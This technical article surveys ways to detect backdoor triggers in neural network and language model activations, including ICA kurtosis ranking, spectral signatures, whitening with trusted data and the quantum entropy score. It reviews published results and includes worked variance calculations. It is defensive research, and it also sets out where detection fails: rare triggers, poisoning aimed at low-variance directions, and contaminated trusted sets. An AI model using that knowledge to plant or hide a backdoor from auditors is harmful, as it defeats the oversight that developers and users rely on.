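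(E[log cosh y] − E[log cosh ν])²,

where ν is a standard Gaussian, for which the average is about 0.375. The other common proxy is excess kurtosis, E[y⁴] − 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian. Kurtosis makes the effect of mixing easy to calculate. If y = z₁s₁ + z₂s₂, where the two sources are independent with variance 1 and z₁² + z₂² = 1, the excess kurtosis of y is z₁⁴ times that of s₁ plus z₂⁴ times that of s₂. Two Laplace sources with an excess kurtosis of 3 each give an equal mixture with only 1.5. A random direction through 768 independent coordinates, each with an excess kurtosis of 30, has about 0.12.

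The table compares the three measures on a trigger that shifts a direction's values by 6 standard deviations, and on a Gaussian direction with ten stray values in a million.

| Values along the direction | Negentropy (nats) | Fall in average log cosh | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in 10% of inputs | 0.40 | 0.053 | 3.0 |
| Trigger in 1% of inputs | 0.10 | 0.041 | 6.6 |
| Trigger in 0.1% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.2 |
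| Ten values in a million, 30 standard deviations out | 0.004 | 0.002 | 7.9 |

Kurtosis ranks the ten stray values above every trigger because it raises each value to the fourth power. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that kurtosis may depend on a few observations in the tails, which may be errors, and they recommend log cosh because it grows slowly. The robustness of log cosh is a drawback when looking for anomalies, since a few extreme values may be what an auditor wants to find. With a million inputs, the sampling error of kurtosis for Gaussian data is about 0.005, so even a value of 1.2 is clear evidence that a direction isn't Gaussian.

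Log cosh can also miss non-Gaussian structure altogether. Flat distributions raise its average and heavy-tailed ones lower it, so the two effects can cancel. *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) constructed non-Gaussian sources for which the proxy is exactly 0, and FastICA's error on them grew with the number of dimensions. *On the Estimation of Entropy in the FastICA Algorithm* (2018) warns that the proxy may differ greatly from true negentropy.

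### Fitting ICA to language models

The most thorough application of this approach to language models is by Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*. They collected one million residual stream activations at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, at random positions in ordinary documents, and ran FastICA on each layer separately. Standard FastICA often failed to converge, so they made three changes to it.

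The first was row normalisation, which divides each activation vector by its length before centring. Transformers produce some vectors that are far longer than the rest, which affects the algorithm's stability. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) explains that varying lengths also make most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. If 1% of vectors are ten times as long as the others, a typical random direction has an excess kurtosis of about 74 without representing any feature. Row normalisation removes this effect, but it would also hide an anomaly that shows up mainly in vector length.

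The second change was a looser test of convergence. FastICA normally accepts a fit only when every component has stopped moving between iterations, so a single unstable component can disqualify a whole layer. Liu and Han also accepted layers in which 95% of components had stopped, and marked the rest as unstable. The third change applied to layers that still failed. Liu and Han refit these using half as many components, and kept halving if necessary, down to 16.

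On GPT-2 Small, the original procedure accepted 2 of 12 layers. Row normalisation alone raised this to 8, the looser test alone raised it to 6, and the two together raised it to 10, before any refitting. Most of the gain therefore came from normalisation, though two of the ten layers passed only because the test was looser. In a later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, every layer has the full 2,304 components after exactly 50 iterations, which suggests that fitting stopped after a fixed number of iterations rather than when it met a convergence test.

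Convergence is weak evidence that the directions are real. Nine normalised layers of GPT-2 Small still passed the strict test with only 1,000 activations, barely more than the model's 768 dimensions. Huang and colleagues find non-Gaussian projections in pure noise when there are so few samples per dimension. The main fits are much less likely to reflect noise, because they use about 1,300 activations per dimension in GPT-2 Small and 434 in Gemma. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the effective ratios are lower, but noise alone is unlikely to explain what Liu and Han found.

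### What the directions respond to

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of the ICA directions with that of 32,768 random directions per layer and with that of directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, autoencoder directions were clearly non-Gaussian, and ICA directions were the most non-Gaussian. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its result mainly confirms that the algorithm works. The autoencoder result is more informative because autoencoders aren't trained to find non-Gaussian directions. It suggests that directions useful for describing activations tend to be non-Gaussian.

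To find out what the ICA directions represent, annotators labelled 50 randomly chosen components from each model. They read the inputs with the highest scores, proposed a label, and then wrote some sentences that should activate the component and others that should not. One component in GPT-2 Small scored −22.4 on the word "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" but only −1.0 when "when" replaced it. (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.)

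Of the 150 components, 127 received a label with high confidence and only 8 remained unclear. The largest group, 54 components, responded to particular words, and another 33 to short phrases. Others followed spelling, sentence structure, topic or repetition. A second expert tested the 127 confident labels on new sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. These figures are impressive, but the second expert already knew the labels, the sample excluded components that hadn't converged, and Liu and Han didn't apply the same procedure to random directions for comparison.

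They also ran two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The first picks the few components that best separate a class of texts, such as world news, from other classes and trains a simple classifier on them. ICA was competitive with public autoencoders and beat principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance. The second test sets the selected components to zero and checks whether this disrupts the classifier for the chosen class more than the classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the autoencoders when a small or moderate number of components were removed, but the autoencoders matched and sometimes beat it when more were removed. Liu and Han caution that results on the second test can depend on the benchmark's settings.

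Both tests show that ICA directions carry useful information, but the tests use class labels to choose the components. An auditor looking for an unknown anomaly has no such labels and must rely on the ranking.

### Where an anomaly would rank

ICA components come in no particular order, so an auditor would have to sort them by a measure such as kurtosis. In the annotated sample, the six components with the highest excess kurtosis respond to the words "after" (298), "end" (268), "data" (234), "any" (194), "down" (191) and "As" with a capital (186). Like the specialist neurons with low entropy, these are ordinary parts of a language model that stand out because they are selective.

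A search for the least Gaussian directions would rank a backdoor direction against these components. The trigger in the table above, with a shift of 6 standard deviations, has an excess kurtosis of 1.2 if it appears in 0.1% of tokens, which would place it below about 140 of the 150 annotated components. If it appeared in 1% of tokens, it would still rank below 128 of them. A trigger with a shift of 20 standard deviations in 0.1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 81, and only 25 components would rank above it. These ranks are rough because the sample mixes layers and models, but they suggest that a backdoor would need to be unusually strong to reach the top of the list. Liu and Han didn't plant a backdoor or any other anomaly, so their results don't test this.

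Liu and Han found that components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. For each component, they took about 20 inputs with strong activations and cut away the earlier text. They recorded how many tokens, counting back from the target token, were enough to return the component to the 15 most active components with the same sign. They averaged this number across the inputs to get the component's effective receptive field. The project's *Future projects* page describes the measure as a heuristic and lists tests of its robustness as future work.

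A harmful behaviour that depends on a long context would not necessarily rank low. In Liu and Han's sample, at least five of the annotated components needed more text than the 11 tokens that the test allowed, and their excess kurtosis was −1.1, 3.4, 19, 75 and 184. The last of these responds to what seems to be a memorised string in computer code, and it ranks seventh among all 150.

The correlation more likely comes from how often a component is active. A feature that is active on many tokens has lower kurtosis than an equally strong one that is active on few, and a component for immigration policy, with a kurtosis of 6.3, can stay active throughout a passage. Part of the correlation may also come from early layers, where most components respond to single words. If these explanations are right, a backdoor that depends on a long context but acts on only a few tokens could still rank highly.

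A behaviour has to appear in the data for this search to find it. Liu and Han cut every document at 1,024 tokens, so a behaviour that needs 2,000 tokens of context would not have appeared in their activations.

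## Ranking directions by singular values

Singular value decomposition ranks directions by their variance, regardless of the shape of the distribution along them. Independent component analysis, by contrast, first rescales every direction to the same variance, so the size of an effect doesn't influence its rank. Ranking by variance should work well for finding a trigger that moves many inputs a long way in the same direction. It works less well for a rare trigger, and language models also have large ordinary effects that can outrank the trigger's.

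### From the activation matrix to a ranked list

Let X be an activation matrix with n rows and d columns, after subtracting each column's mean. In the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ, the columns of V are called the right singular vectors. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance of all directions orthogonal to those before it.

Substituting X = USVᵀ into the covariance matrix XᵀX/n gives V(S²/n)Vᵀ. The right singular vectors are therefore the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue s²/n is the variance along its vector. This procedure is called principal component analysis. Multiplying a column of U by its singular value gives every input's projection on the matching direction, and an auditor can use these projections to decide which inputs to read first.

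### How much variance a trigger adds

Suppose a share e of inputs contains a trigger that shifts their activations by a vector D and changes nothing else. The overall mean then moves by eD. Measured from the new mean, the ordinary inputs lie on average at −eD and the triggered ones at (1 − e)D, so the extra variance along D is

(1 − e) · e²|D|² + e · (1 − e)²|D|² = e(1 − e)|D|².

A direction at an angle θ to D gains cos²θ times this amount, so directions at right angles to D gain nothing. For a rare trigger, the extra variance is nearly proportional to the share of triggered inputs, but it grows with the square of the shift.

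In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 inputs to a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the variance without a trigger is 1 in every direction except one, where a natural feature such as the topic of the text gives it a variance of 50. A trigger in 1% of the inputs shifts their activations by 10, at right angles to the natural direction. The variance along the direction of this shift is then 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100, or 1.99.

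The 100 triggered inputs lie 10 standard deviations from the others along D, so a histogram along D would expose them. But the natural direction ranks higher because its variance is about 50, which is 25 times the variance along D. D would not rank first for any share e of triggered inputs, because e(1 − e) never exceeds 0.25 and the variance along D therefore never exceeds 26. At a share of 1%, the shift would have to be about 70 standard deviations instead of 10 for D to rank first.

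With only one natural direction, the planted direction still ranks second, and an auditor would find it quickly. But real networks have many natural directions. If the kth natural direction had variance 50/k (50, 25, 16.7 and so on), the planted direction would rank 26th.

The assumption that D is at a right angle to the natural direction is also convenient. If D were at 45 degrees to it, the first singular vector would capture half of the extra variance. The second would have a variance of about 1.49 and would point along the part of D perpendicular to the first, 45 degrees away from D.

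### Noise and the detection limit

These are true variances, but an auditor only has estimates from a sample. Even if every direction has a true variance of 1, some will look stronger by chance, and the leading singular vector is the one that looks strongest. By the Marchenko–Pastur theorem, the resulting eigenvalues, which are the estimated variances, range from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)² in large samples, where c is the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Here c is 0.1, so pure noise produces estimated variances from 0.47 up to a noise edge of 1.73.

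Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, calculated the measured variances when a few directions have a different true variance from the rest. If a direction's true variance λ exceeds 1 + √c, or 1.32 in the example, its measured variance approaches λ + cλ/(λ − 1), which lies above the noise edge. If λ is between 1 and that threshold, the direction does not stand out from the noise. The threshold is lower than the noise edge because it applies to the true variance, which sampling inflates, so that a true variance of 1.5 gives a measured variance of 1.8.

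| Direction | True variance | Expected measured variance | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural feature | 50 | 50.1 | 708 |
| Trigger in 1% of inputs | 1.99 | 2.19 | 148 |
| Strongest direction in the noise | 1 | 1.73 | 132 |
| Trigger in 0.2% of inputs | 1.20 | hidden in the noise | hidden in the noise |

The formulas describe the limit of very large matrices, but they work well at realistic sizes. In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 inputs, Baik and Silverstein predicted measured variances of 4.67 and 3.75 for two strong directions and observed 4.59 and 3.78. Using only the values −1 and 1 gave similar results, so the background need not be Gaussian.

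Even above the limit, the estimated direction is only approximate. At a variance of 1.99, a formula in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a squared cosine of 0.82 between the estimated and true directions, an angle of about 25 degrees. Below the limit, the estimate is useless. With a single unusual direction, the leading singular vector ends up at right angles to the true one (*Sparse PCA*, 2024). The largest eigenvalue doesn't help either, because it behaves as it would in pure noise (*High dimensional PCA*, 2020).

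This is the case for the trigger at a share of 0.2%, even though its 20 inputs still lie 10 standard deviations out along D. More data would solve this part of the problem. With about 25,000 inputs the limit falls to 1.20, and with a million the trigger would be easy to tell from noise. However, the natural direction would still rank above the trigger.

The figure of 1.73 does not work as a threshold for real models, because the theory assumes independent inputs and a background with equal variance in almost every direction. Tokens from the same document are not independent, and activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Many ordinary directions will therefore exceed the edge, so exceeding it is weak evidence that a direction is anomalous.

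### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) is the best-known use of this idea against backdoors. Its method scores training images using the leading singular vector, so the results are also evidence about whether that vector can expose a trigger.

They call the clean and poisoned images of a class spectrally separable if a single threshold on the distance from the mean along v, the leading singular vector, nearly divides them. Fewer than a share ε of the clean images may lie beyond the threshold, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones may lie within it, where ε is the share of poisoned images. They prove that this holds if

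|D|² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where D is the difference between the two groups' means and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. In the worked example, the natural direction makes σ² equal to 50, so a 1% trigger would need a shift of at least 173. Without the natural direction, 24.5 would be enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues made no attempt to find the best constant.

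The algorithm has five steps.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the activations of a late layer and subtract the class mean.
3. Compute the leading right singular vector and score each image by the square of its projection on it.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned.
5. Train a new network on what remains.

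Tran and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, using a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In their 16 main runs, the attack succeeded on 74% to 99.9% of triggered test images before the defence was applied. The defence removed every poisoned image in nine of these runs. After retraining, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%, although the defence also discards many clean training images.

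The worst run left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place, and the next worst left 24. The backdoor had also worked least well in these two runs. This fits Tran and colleagues' explanation that a network amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label so well. They found no usable signal when they applied the method directly to the pixels.

The paper's figures can also be used to check whether the leading singular vector points towards the trigger. In one experiment, adding poisoned cars to the cat class shifted the mean activation by 7.34. If 500 images were added to 5,000, as in the paper's plots, then e is 1/11, D has a length of about 81, and the formula predicts an extra variance of about 540. The leading singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, so the variance rose from 207 to 645. If the poisoned images vary no more than the clean ones, variation within the two groups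 accounts for at most 207 of the 645, and the vector must lie within roughly 26 degrees of D.

Tran and colleagues also tried to weaken the method by merging cats and dogs into one class of pets, which increases the natural variance. In all eight runs with poisoned cars in the merged class, the defence still removed every poisoned image. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because images of two kinds of animal vary less than the text that a language model processes.

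### Failures and repairs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested spectral signatures in *PiDAn*, which proposes a rival method. They added 400 poisoned images to a class of 800 genuine photographs and removed the 15% with the highest scores. Across ten pairs of classes, this removed between 0 and 174 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after retraining. In three trials on traffic signs, spectral signatures removed 23, 105 and 215 of 800 poisoned images.

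The comparison on photographs is not entirely fair, because removing 15% of 1,200 images takes out 180, and even a perfect ranking would have removed only 45% of the poisoned ones. On average, though, only about 101 of the 180 removed images were poisoned, compared with 60 for a random choice. In one pair of classes, all the removed images were genuine, so the leading singular vector must have reflected some natural difference between the images.

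PiDAn assumes that poisoned images vary less than genuine ones. It scales each activation vector to length 1, discards the leading directions that hold 95% of the variance, and finds the strongest direction in what remains. It then tests whether the images' weights along that direction form one group or two. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it identified 95% to 98% of poisoned images, but wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of genuine photographs and 12% to 13% of genuine traffic signs. The method needs some clean images to centre the data, and it fell below its detection threshold when there were 5% as many poisoned images as genuine ones.

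Another repair keeps the leading directions but uses more of them. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, on models that write one-line summaries of Python functions. A trigger in the code made the model produce a fixed, false summary. They tried three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates and scored examples with the top *k* singular vectors, for *k* from 1 to 50. The table gives the average attack success after the defence and retraining.

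| Share of poisoned training examples | 1 to 3 singular vectors | 10 to 50 singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The result at 1% matches the variance formula. A rare trigger adds little variance, so its direction ranks below several natural ones, and a score based on the first three directions misses it. Le and colleagues conclude that higher poisoning rates require fewer vectors, but the differences at 5% and 10% are smaller than the margins of error.

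The defence did worse when more of the data was poisoned, possibly because an attack can succeed with only a few poisoned examples left. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time even at a 1% poisoning rate, so at a 10% rate the defence could remove nine tenths of the poisoned examples and still fail. This would also explain why the share of poisoned examples removed correlated only weakly with attack success (rank correlation 0.31). The share of clean examples in the remaining data correlated more strongly (0.76).

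Le and colleagues judge the usual setting of ten vectors to be suboptimal in six of nine scenarios. However, another setting gave lower attack success in only five of them, since both settings reduced it to zero in the sixth. For one trigger at a 5% rate, the best setting reduced attack success to 4.3%, compared with 100% for the usual one. But no setting worked best in every scenario, and they found the best one for each by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, which a real defender does not have.

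The original score is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a newer backdoor defence, also projects each example onto the leading singular vector, but it does not square the result and flags only examples well above the mean. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, an unsquared score needs a rule for choosing the sign, or the poisoned examples may all fall below the mean.

### What fills the top of the list in a language model

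A language model's residual stream contains ordinary effects that are much stronger than a typical trigger. The clearest case is the massive activations described earlier, which Sun and colleagues define as values that exceed 100 and are at least around 1,000 times the median. In many models these values occur mainly at the first token, so they contribute to the variance much as a trigger does, by shifting a small share of rows a long way in the same direction.

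If one token in 1,000 carries LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation, about 2,557, it adds about 6,500 to the variance of that activation's coordinate. The variance was below 1 at the ordinary positions that Sun and colleagues measured. Subtracting the column mean does not remove this variance, because the activation is constant only across first tokens.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a related result for the activations of a single text, without subtracting the mean. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then the largest singular value satisfies

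s₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. The proof is short. The square of s₁ is the largest value of |Xv|² over all unit vectors v, and choosing v along the first token's vector already gives M + αR. If the first of 1,000 vectors is 100 times as long as each of the others, the leading direction holds at least 91% of the sum of squares.

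The same tokens are usually attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin. So an auditor who finds this direction at the top of the list has found a standard part of how these models work.

Outlier dimensions are coordinates with large values on many tokens, while massive activations occur on very few. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them coincided with the coordinates of massive activations. Outlier dimensions can also have a function. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* cites a finding that those in the last layer steadily raise the scores of frequent tokens.

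Leaving out the first token of each text doesn't always solve the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the share of variance along the leading direction, using texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |

In GPT-2, the first token accounts for almost all of the effect. In the two Pythia models, the leading direction stays dominant even when the first token is excluded, perhaps because other tokens have similar values. Excluding special tokens as well made no difference.

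A more general remedy is to divide each vector by its length, as Liu and Han did before fitting ICA. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so a token that makes up one row in 1,000 can add no more than 0.004 to the variance in any direction.

Future models may not need such repairs. Park and colleagues, cited in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by replacing the standard optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Without the outliers, the next strongest directions would top the list, but these may still be ordinary features of the text.

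### Looking at middle and small singular values

If ordinary effects fill the top of the ranking, an anomaly may be further down. The planted direction in the worked example would be in the middle of a realistic spectrum. PiDAn discards the leading directions for a similar reason.

The directions with the smallest singular values can also be informative. On data without triggers, a direction reserved for a backdoor may have almost no variance, like the silent neurons discussed earlier. Baik and Silverstein show that unusually weak directions are also detectable if there are more inputs than dimensions. A true variance below 1 − √c, or 0.68 in the worked example, then produces a measured variance below the lower end of the noise range. However, a weak direction may just be one that the model doesn't use.

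An attacker could aim for a direction in which clean activations vary little. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which clean activations vary widely in every direction except one, and all the poisoned examples lie along that one. As the clean variance in the other directions increases, the leading singular vector becomes almost perpendicular to the poisoned direction. The poisoned examples can still be extreme compared with the small clean variance along their own direction, so some methods whiten the data with a clean reference set before ranking.

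Without such a reference, the middle of the spectrum is hard to use because it contains hundreds of candidates and no natural place to stop. The singular vectors are also less reliable there, because neighbouring variances are close together. Suppose a planted direction has a variance of 1.99 and a natural one has 2.00. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, they would typically have a chance covariance of about 0.02, which would rotate both estimated vectors by about 38 degrees. The auditor would then inspect two mixtures of the trigger and the natural feature, and might not be able to make sense of either.

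### Spectral entropy and effective rank

Entropy can also summarise the whole list of singular values. Dividing each squared singular value by the sum of all the squares gives shares pⱼ that add up to 1, and the spectral entropy is −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ. It is 0 if only one singular value is nonzero and ln d if all d directions are equally strong. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, which is the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy.

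Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used spectral entropy, which they call matrix-based entropy, to study how activations change from layer to layer. In six language models, the entropy fell sharply in the layers where the first token's vector became very long. The changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. To test whether one caused the other, they removed the contribution of the first MLP layer to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

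This is good evidence that a single token can determine a layer's spectral entropy, so a low value may indicate only a massive activation.

Both measures use only the singular values, so they don't rank directions and would not change if every direction in the layer were rotated. They are also insensitive to a small anomaly. In the worked example, the effective rank is 870.6 without the trigger and 870.4 with it in 1% of inputs. An auditor could use these measures to compare layers or to notice that one direction dominates, but would need the singular vectors to identify that direction.

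## Comparing with trusted data and the quantum entropy score

Ranking directions by variance does not account for how much variance is normal in each direction. Trusted data, inputs on which the network presumably behaves normally, can provide a baseline. An auditor can then look for directions along which activations vary more on new inputs than on trusted ones.

### Whitening by trusted data

Let T be the covariance matrix of the activations on trusted inputs and N the covariance matrix on new inputs. Multiplying each centred activation vector by W = T^(−1/2) whitens the trusted data, so that their variance is 1 in every direction. The same multiplication turns the covariance of the new data into WNW. The eigenvalues of this matrix are ratios of new variance to trusted variance, and the largest is the highest ratio in any direction.

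In the previous section's example, a natural direction such as topic had a variance of 50, and a trigger in 1% of inputs raised the variance along its own direction from 1 to 1.99. Whitening with an accurate trusted covariance reduces the topic variance to 1 but leaves the trigger's at 1.99, so the trigger's direction ranks first. It would still rank first with many natural directions, whereas ranking by raw variance put it 26th.

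Whitening also shrinks any part of the trigger's shift that lies along a direction in which the data naturally varies a lot. If the shift of 10 is at 45 degrees to the topic direction, the highest ratio falls to 1.50. If it lies entirely along the topic direction, the ratio is only 1.02, because 10 is 1.4 standard deviations in that direction.

The top direction u in the whitened space corresponds to two different vectors in the original space. Projecting the original activations on Wu gives the same scores as projecting the whitened ones on u, so Wu is the vector to use for choosing which inputs to read. W⁻¹u is the direction in which the trigger moves the activations. In the 45-degree case, W⁻¹u recovers the trigger's shift, while Wu is almost at right angles to the topic direction. The vector that detects the trigger therefore may not be the one to remove when an auditor wants to eliminate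 the trigger's effect.

### Problems with the trusted set

Estimating a covariance matrix takes a lot of data. With fewer trusted inputs than dimensions, the trusted variance is 0 in some directions and W does not exist. The residual streams of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so 1,000 trusted prompts would leave more than 3,000 directions with no variance. Johnston and colleagues had this problem with one of their detectors and kept only the directions in which the trusted data vary. This makes the calculation possible but discards any anomaly in the other directions.

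Even when the trusted inputs outnumber the dimensions, errors in their covariance inflate the ratios. Let c be the number of dimensions divided by the number of new inputs, and t the same for trusted inputs. In large samples, pure noise then produces ratios up to

((1 + √(c + t − ct)) / (1 − t))².

With unlimited trusted data, t is 0 and the formula gives the noise edge of 1.73 found earlier. The table applies the formula to the worked example, which has 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 new inputs.

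| Trusted inputs | Highest ratio from noise | Expected ratio for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.81 | 2.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.55 | 2.74 |
| 5,000 | 3.65 | 3.66 |
| 2,000 | 12.1 | hidden in the noise |

Five trusted inputs per dimension are barely enough here, and two per dimension are far too few.

The trusted set may also be contaminated with the trigger. If it contains the trigger as often as the new data, the ratio is 1 and the trigger no longer stands out in the ranking. If it contains the trigger half as often, in 0.5% of inputs, the ratio is 1.33, only just above the detection limit, which is 1.32 even with unlimited trusted data.

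The new data may also differ from the trusted data for harmless reasons. For example, if they cover a wider range of topics, and the variance along the topic direction rises from 50 to 150, that direction has a ratio of 3 and ranks above the trigger. The auditor still has to work out whether the changes that whitening finds matter.

### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, the data may have excess variance in more than one direction, for example because they contain two triggers. Scoring inputs by the top direction alone misses inputs that are unusual in another direction. Distance from the mean uses every direction, but adds noise from hundreds of irrelevant ones. Dong and colleagues designed the quantum entropy score (QUE) as a compromise between these two methods.

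They look for a set of weights over directions that favours high variance but doesn't concentrate on a single direction. A matrix U can represent such weights: its eigenvectors are the directions, and its eigenvalues are the weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. They choose U to maximise

α tr(UΣ) + S(U),

where Σ is the covariance of the data, tr(UΣ) is the weighted average of the variances, and S(U) = −tr(U ln U) is the entropy of the weights. Physicists call S(U) the quantum entropy, hence the name. The constant α sets how much variance counts relative to entropy.

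The solution takes two steps.

1. Find the directions. For fixed weights, the entropy is the same whatever the directions are. The average variance is highest when the directions are the eigenvectors vᵢ of Σ and the largest weights go to the largest variances λᵢ.
2. Find the weights. What remains is to maximise α Σ wᵢλᵢ − Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one direction to another changes nothing, so αλᵢ − ln wᵢ must be the same for every i. Since the weights add up to 1, wᵢ = exp(αλᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αλⱼ).

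In matrix form, U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ). The score of an input x is its squared displacement from the mean μ along each direction, multiplied by that direction's weight and added up:

τ(x) = Σ wᵢ (vᵢ · (x − μ))².

At α = 0, all d directions have a weight of 1/d, and the score is the squared distance from the mean, divided by d. As α goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the top direction.

Suppose the variances are 4, 3 and 1. With α = 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which gives weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The table shows how three points would score.

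| Displacement from the mean | α = 0 (distance) | α = 1 | α → ∞ (top direction only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 along the first direction | 1.33 | 2.82 | 4 |
| 2 along the second direction | 1.33 | 1.04 | 0 |
| 2.5 along the third direction | 2.08 | 0.22 | 0 |

If the first two directions have excess variance and the third is ordinary, only the middle rule ranks both suspicious points above the ordinary one. Ranking by distance puts the ordinary point first, and scoring by the top direction alone gives the ordinary point the same score as the point displaced along the second direction.

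The weights depend on the scale of the data. Doubling every activation raises the variances from 4, 3 and 1 to 16, 12 and 4, and with α still at 1 the first direction then gets 98% of the weight. For outlier detection, Dong and colleagues therefore recommend first dividing the covariance by its largest eigenvalue, and they suggest α = 4 as a rule of thumb. For the original variances, this gives the same weights as α = 1 without the division.

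This setting spreads the weight widely when there are many dimensions. In the worked example with 1,000 dimensions, the trigger's direction gets only 0.7% of the weight after whitening, which is still seven times an equal share. If the covariance is known exactly, the average triggered input scores about 16 standard deviations above the average normal one, compared with 2.2 for distance alone. Using only the top direction would separate them even better, since there is only one trigger to find.

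Dong and colleagues tested the score on data with planted outliers. One test used artificial Gaussian data in 128 dimensions. Another mixed words from *Sherlock Holmes* with words from Wikipedia articles, represented as 100-dimensional vectors, and a third added dead pixels to photographs. They whitened the word and photograph data using a separate sample of clean data. In all three tests, QUE had a higher AUROC than scoring by distance or by the top direction over a wide range of α. On the artificial data, its advantage over the top direction grew as the outliers spread over more directions.

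These results are about ranking inputs. QUE ranks directions in the same order as whitening alone. The exponential preserves order, so the direction with the most variance always has the largest weight. An auditor looking for components therefore benefits from the trusted covariance but can ignore the choice of α.

### Whitening without a trusted set

A defender who trains a model on suspect data may have no trusted set. Whitening with the covariance of the suspect data would not work, because it would scale every direction, including the trigger's, to a variance of 1. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) instead uses robust statistics, which limit how much a small group of outliers can affect an estimate.

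Their defence first estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples from the mixed data. It then whitens all the examples with these estimates, which amplifies the poisoned examples' signature along the top directions, and uses the quantum entropy score to decide which examples to remove. Tran and colleagues proved that spectral signatures work when the trigger's shift is large enough relative to the largest variance within either group. This suggests that whitening should help, because it brings that variance down to about 1 for the clean examples.

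Hayase and colleagues report that their defence completely removes the backdoor whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, even where earlier methods could not detect the poisoned examples. This result covers only the attacks in their benchmark. The method also relies on poisoned examples being rare. If they made up a large part of a class, a robust estimator would have no basis for treating them as outliers.

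### Testing the score on "quirky" language models

Johnston and colleagues ran the most detailed test of QUE on language models, using the "quirky" models described earlier, which follow a faulty rule when certain names appear. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B on separate tasks, including arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and science questions.

In an earlier version of these tasks, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names instead. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names for normal prompts and twelve Bob-like names for anomalous ones. A good detector therefore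 had to treat new names and harder questions as normal while still detecting the faulty rule.

They whitened the test activations with the trusted covariance, then computed QUE from the covariance of the whitened activations, measuring displacements from the trusted mean. This method uses the test prompts without their labels, but it needs a batch of new prompts, so it can't score the first anomalous prompt when it arrives.

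Averaged over tasks, the AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. The Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the trusted mean after whitening, reached 0.816 and 0.741 without using the test covariance. The AUROC varied widely between tasks, as shown here with scores combined across layers.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
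| Modular addition | 1.000* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622* |
| Population of a city | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Natural language inference | 0.814 | 0.571* |
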